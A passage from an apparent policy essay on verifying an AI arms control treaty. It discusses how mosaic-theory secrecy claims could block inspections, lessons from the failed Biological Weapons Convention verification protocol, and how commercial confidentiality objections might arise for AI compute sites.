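States could also exaggerate the danger. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) makes the best-known version of this criticism, about American secrecy law. *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio report from the time, summarizes his argument that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse. Almost any fact could become revealing when combined with another, so an agency can defend almost any refusal to disclose information without saying which combination it fears.

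According to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, the government has increasingly used the mosaic theory to resist requests for information since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Charles Davis, who has long studied government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that it can justify withholding whatever officials consider dangerous. Pallitto, in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, argues that courts can and should limit its use in cases about state secrets and detainees.

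Jaffer writes in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument for doing something. The census reconstruction supports the description, but it does not show that a particular chip count at Site 1 would reveal anything.

Mosaic claims would be harder to check under a treaty than in American courts, which can examine an agency's claim if they choose to. Two rival states would have no such judge unless they created one. An inspected party that was cheating could refuse a request by claiming that the answer might complete a mosaic and that explaining further would reveal the secret. A state that wanted no inspections could make the same claim about every request. Daley warns that some objections to AI verification will be attempts to kill an agreement, disguised as engineering requirements. He means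 claims that cheaters could escape detection, but claims about leakage could serve the same purpose.

An inspected party with a real concern could support it by having two groups of independent analysts try to infer the invented secrets of an invented site, one group with the disputed kind of record and one without. Suppose each group gave 100 answers, and the group without the record got 30 right. If the group with it got 60 right, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the concern would deserve serious attention. If it got 34 right, the difference could easily be luck.

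Using an invented site would avoid exposing the real one. Daley proposes something similar for claims about evasion, with a jointly trusted panel that would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and uncertainty. The test would be better at confirming leaks than at ruling them out, because reliably detecting a real improvement from 30 to 34 percent would take more than 1,000 answers from each group.

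The alternative a state offers when it refuses an inspection is also informative. A state that wants to hide only the purpose of a military job should be willing to let trusted hardware check the job's size. If it rejects every alternative, its rival has reason to doubt its motive. The treaty could also allow each side a fixed number of unexplained refusals, perhaps ten in ten years, so that a state would have to save them for its most important secrets. A cheater could use its refusals to hide a violation, so inspectors would still need another way to check compliance.

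### The biological weapons protocol

When states cannot settle such claims, a treaty can be left without a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since the 1970s but has no standing international verification system. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and facility visits.

Drug and biotechnology companies, particularly in the United States, objected that visitors could learn how they made their products. They had reason to worry about even one visit, since a visitor could take a tiny sample of a valuable microbe and grow more of it. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing in part that it would put confidential business information at risk, and the negotiations collapsed.

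The objection was plausible. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses. Their earlier example, the fermentation plant, is an extreme case. Years of visits could also show which products a company was developing and how quickly.

There were also reasons for skepticism. American drug companies already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, who could see a great deal. The American chemical industry had trade secrets too, but it had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections. The drug companies could reply that American regulators do not report to foreign governments, and that a chemical process, unlike a microbe, cannot be grown from a trace on an inspector's clothing. Their best argument was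 about who would inspect and what they could carry away, which negotiators could have addressed with managed access and rules on samples.

Commercial secrecy was only one of the disputes, and Daley says that disagreements over defensive biological research and export controls also contributed to the failure. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether inspections happened automatically. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, compared with 58.69 for START I. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain such low scores better than the danger of the weapons does. The scores depend on the weights they chose, and cannot show whether a government that complained about secrecy was sincere.

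Like START, an AI treaty between the United States and China would have two powerful parties who could each demand inspections of the other. Wan and colleagues found the strongest verification in agreements of this kind. But Site 1 would resemble the fermentation plant, since private companies would keep valuable secrets in the halls that inspectors had to check.

AI companies could raise almost the same objection as the drug companies. Negotiators could ask them to test it early by giving a competitor's engineers ten years of mock inspection reports and seeing how much of an invented training method the engineers could reconstruct.
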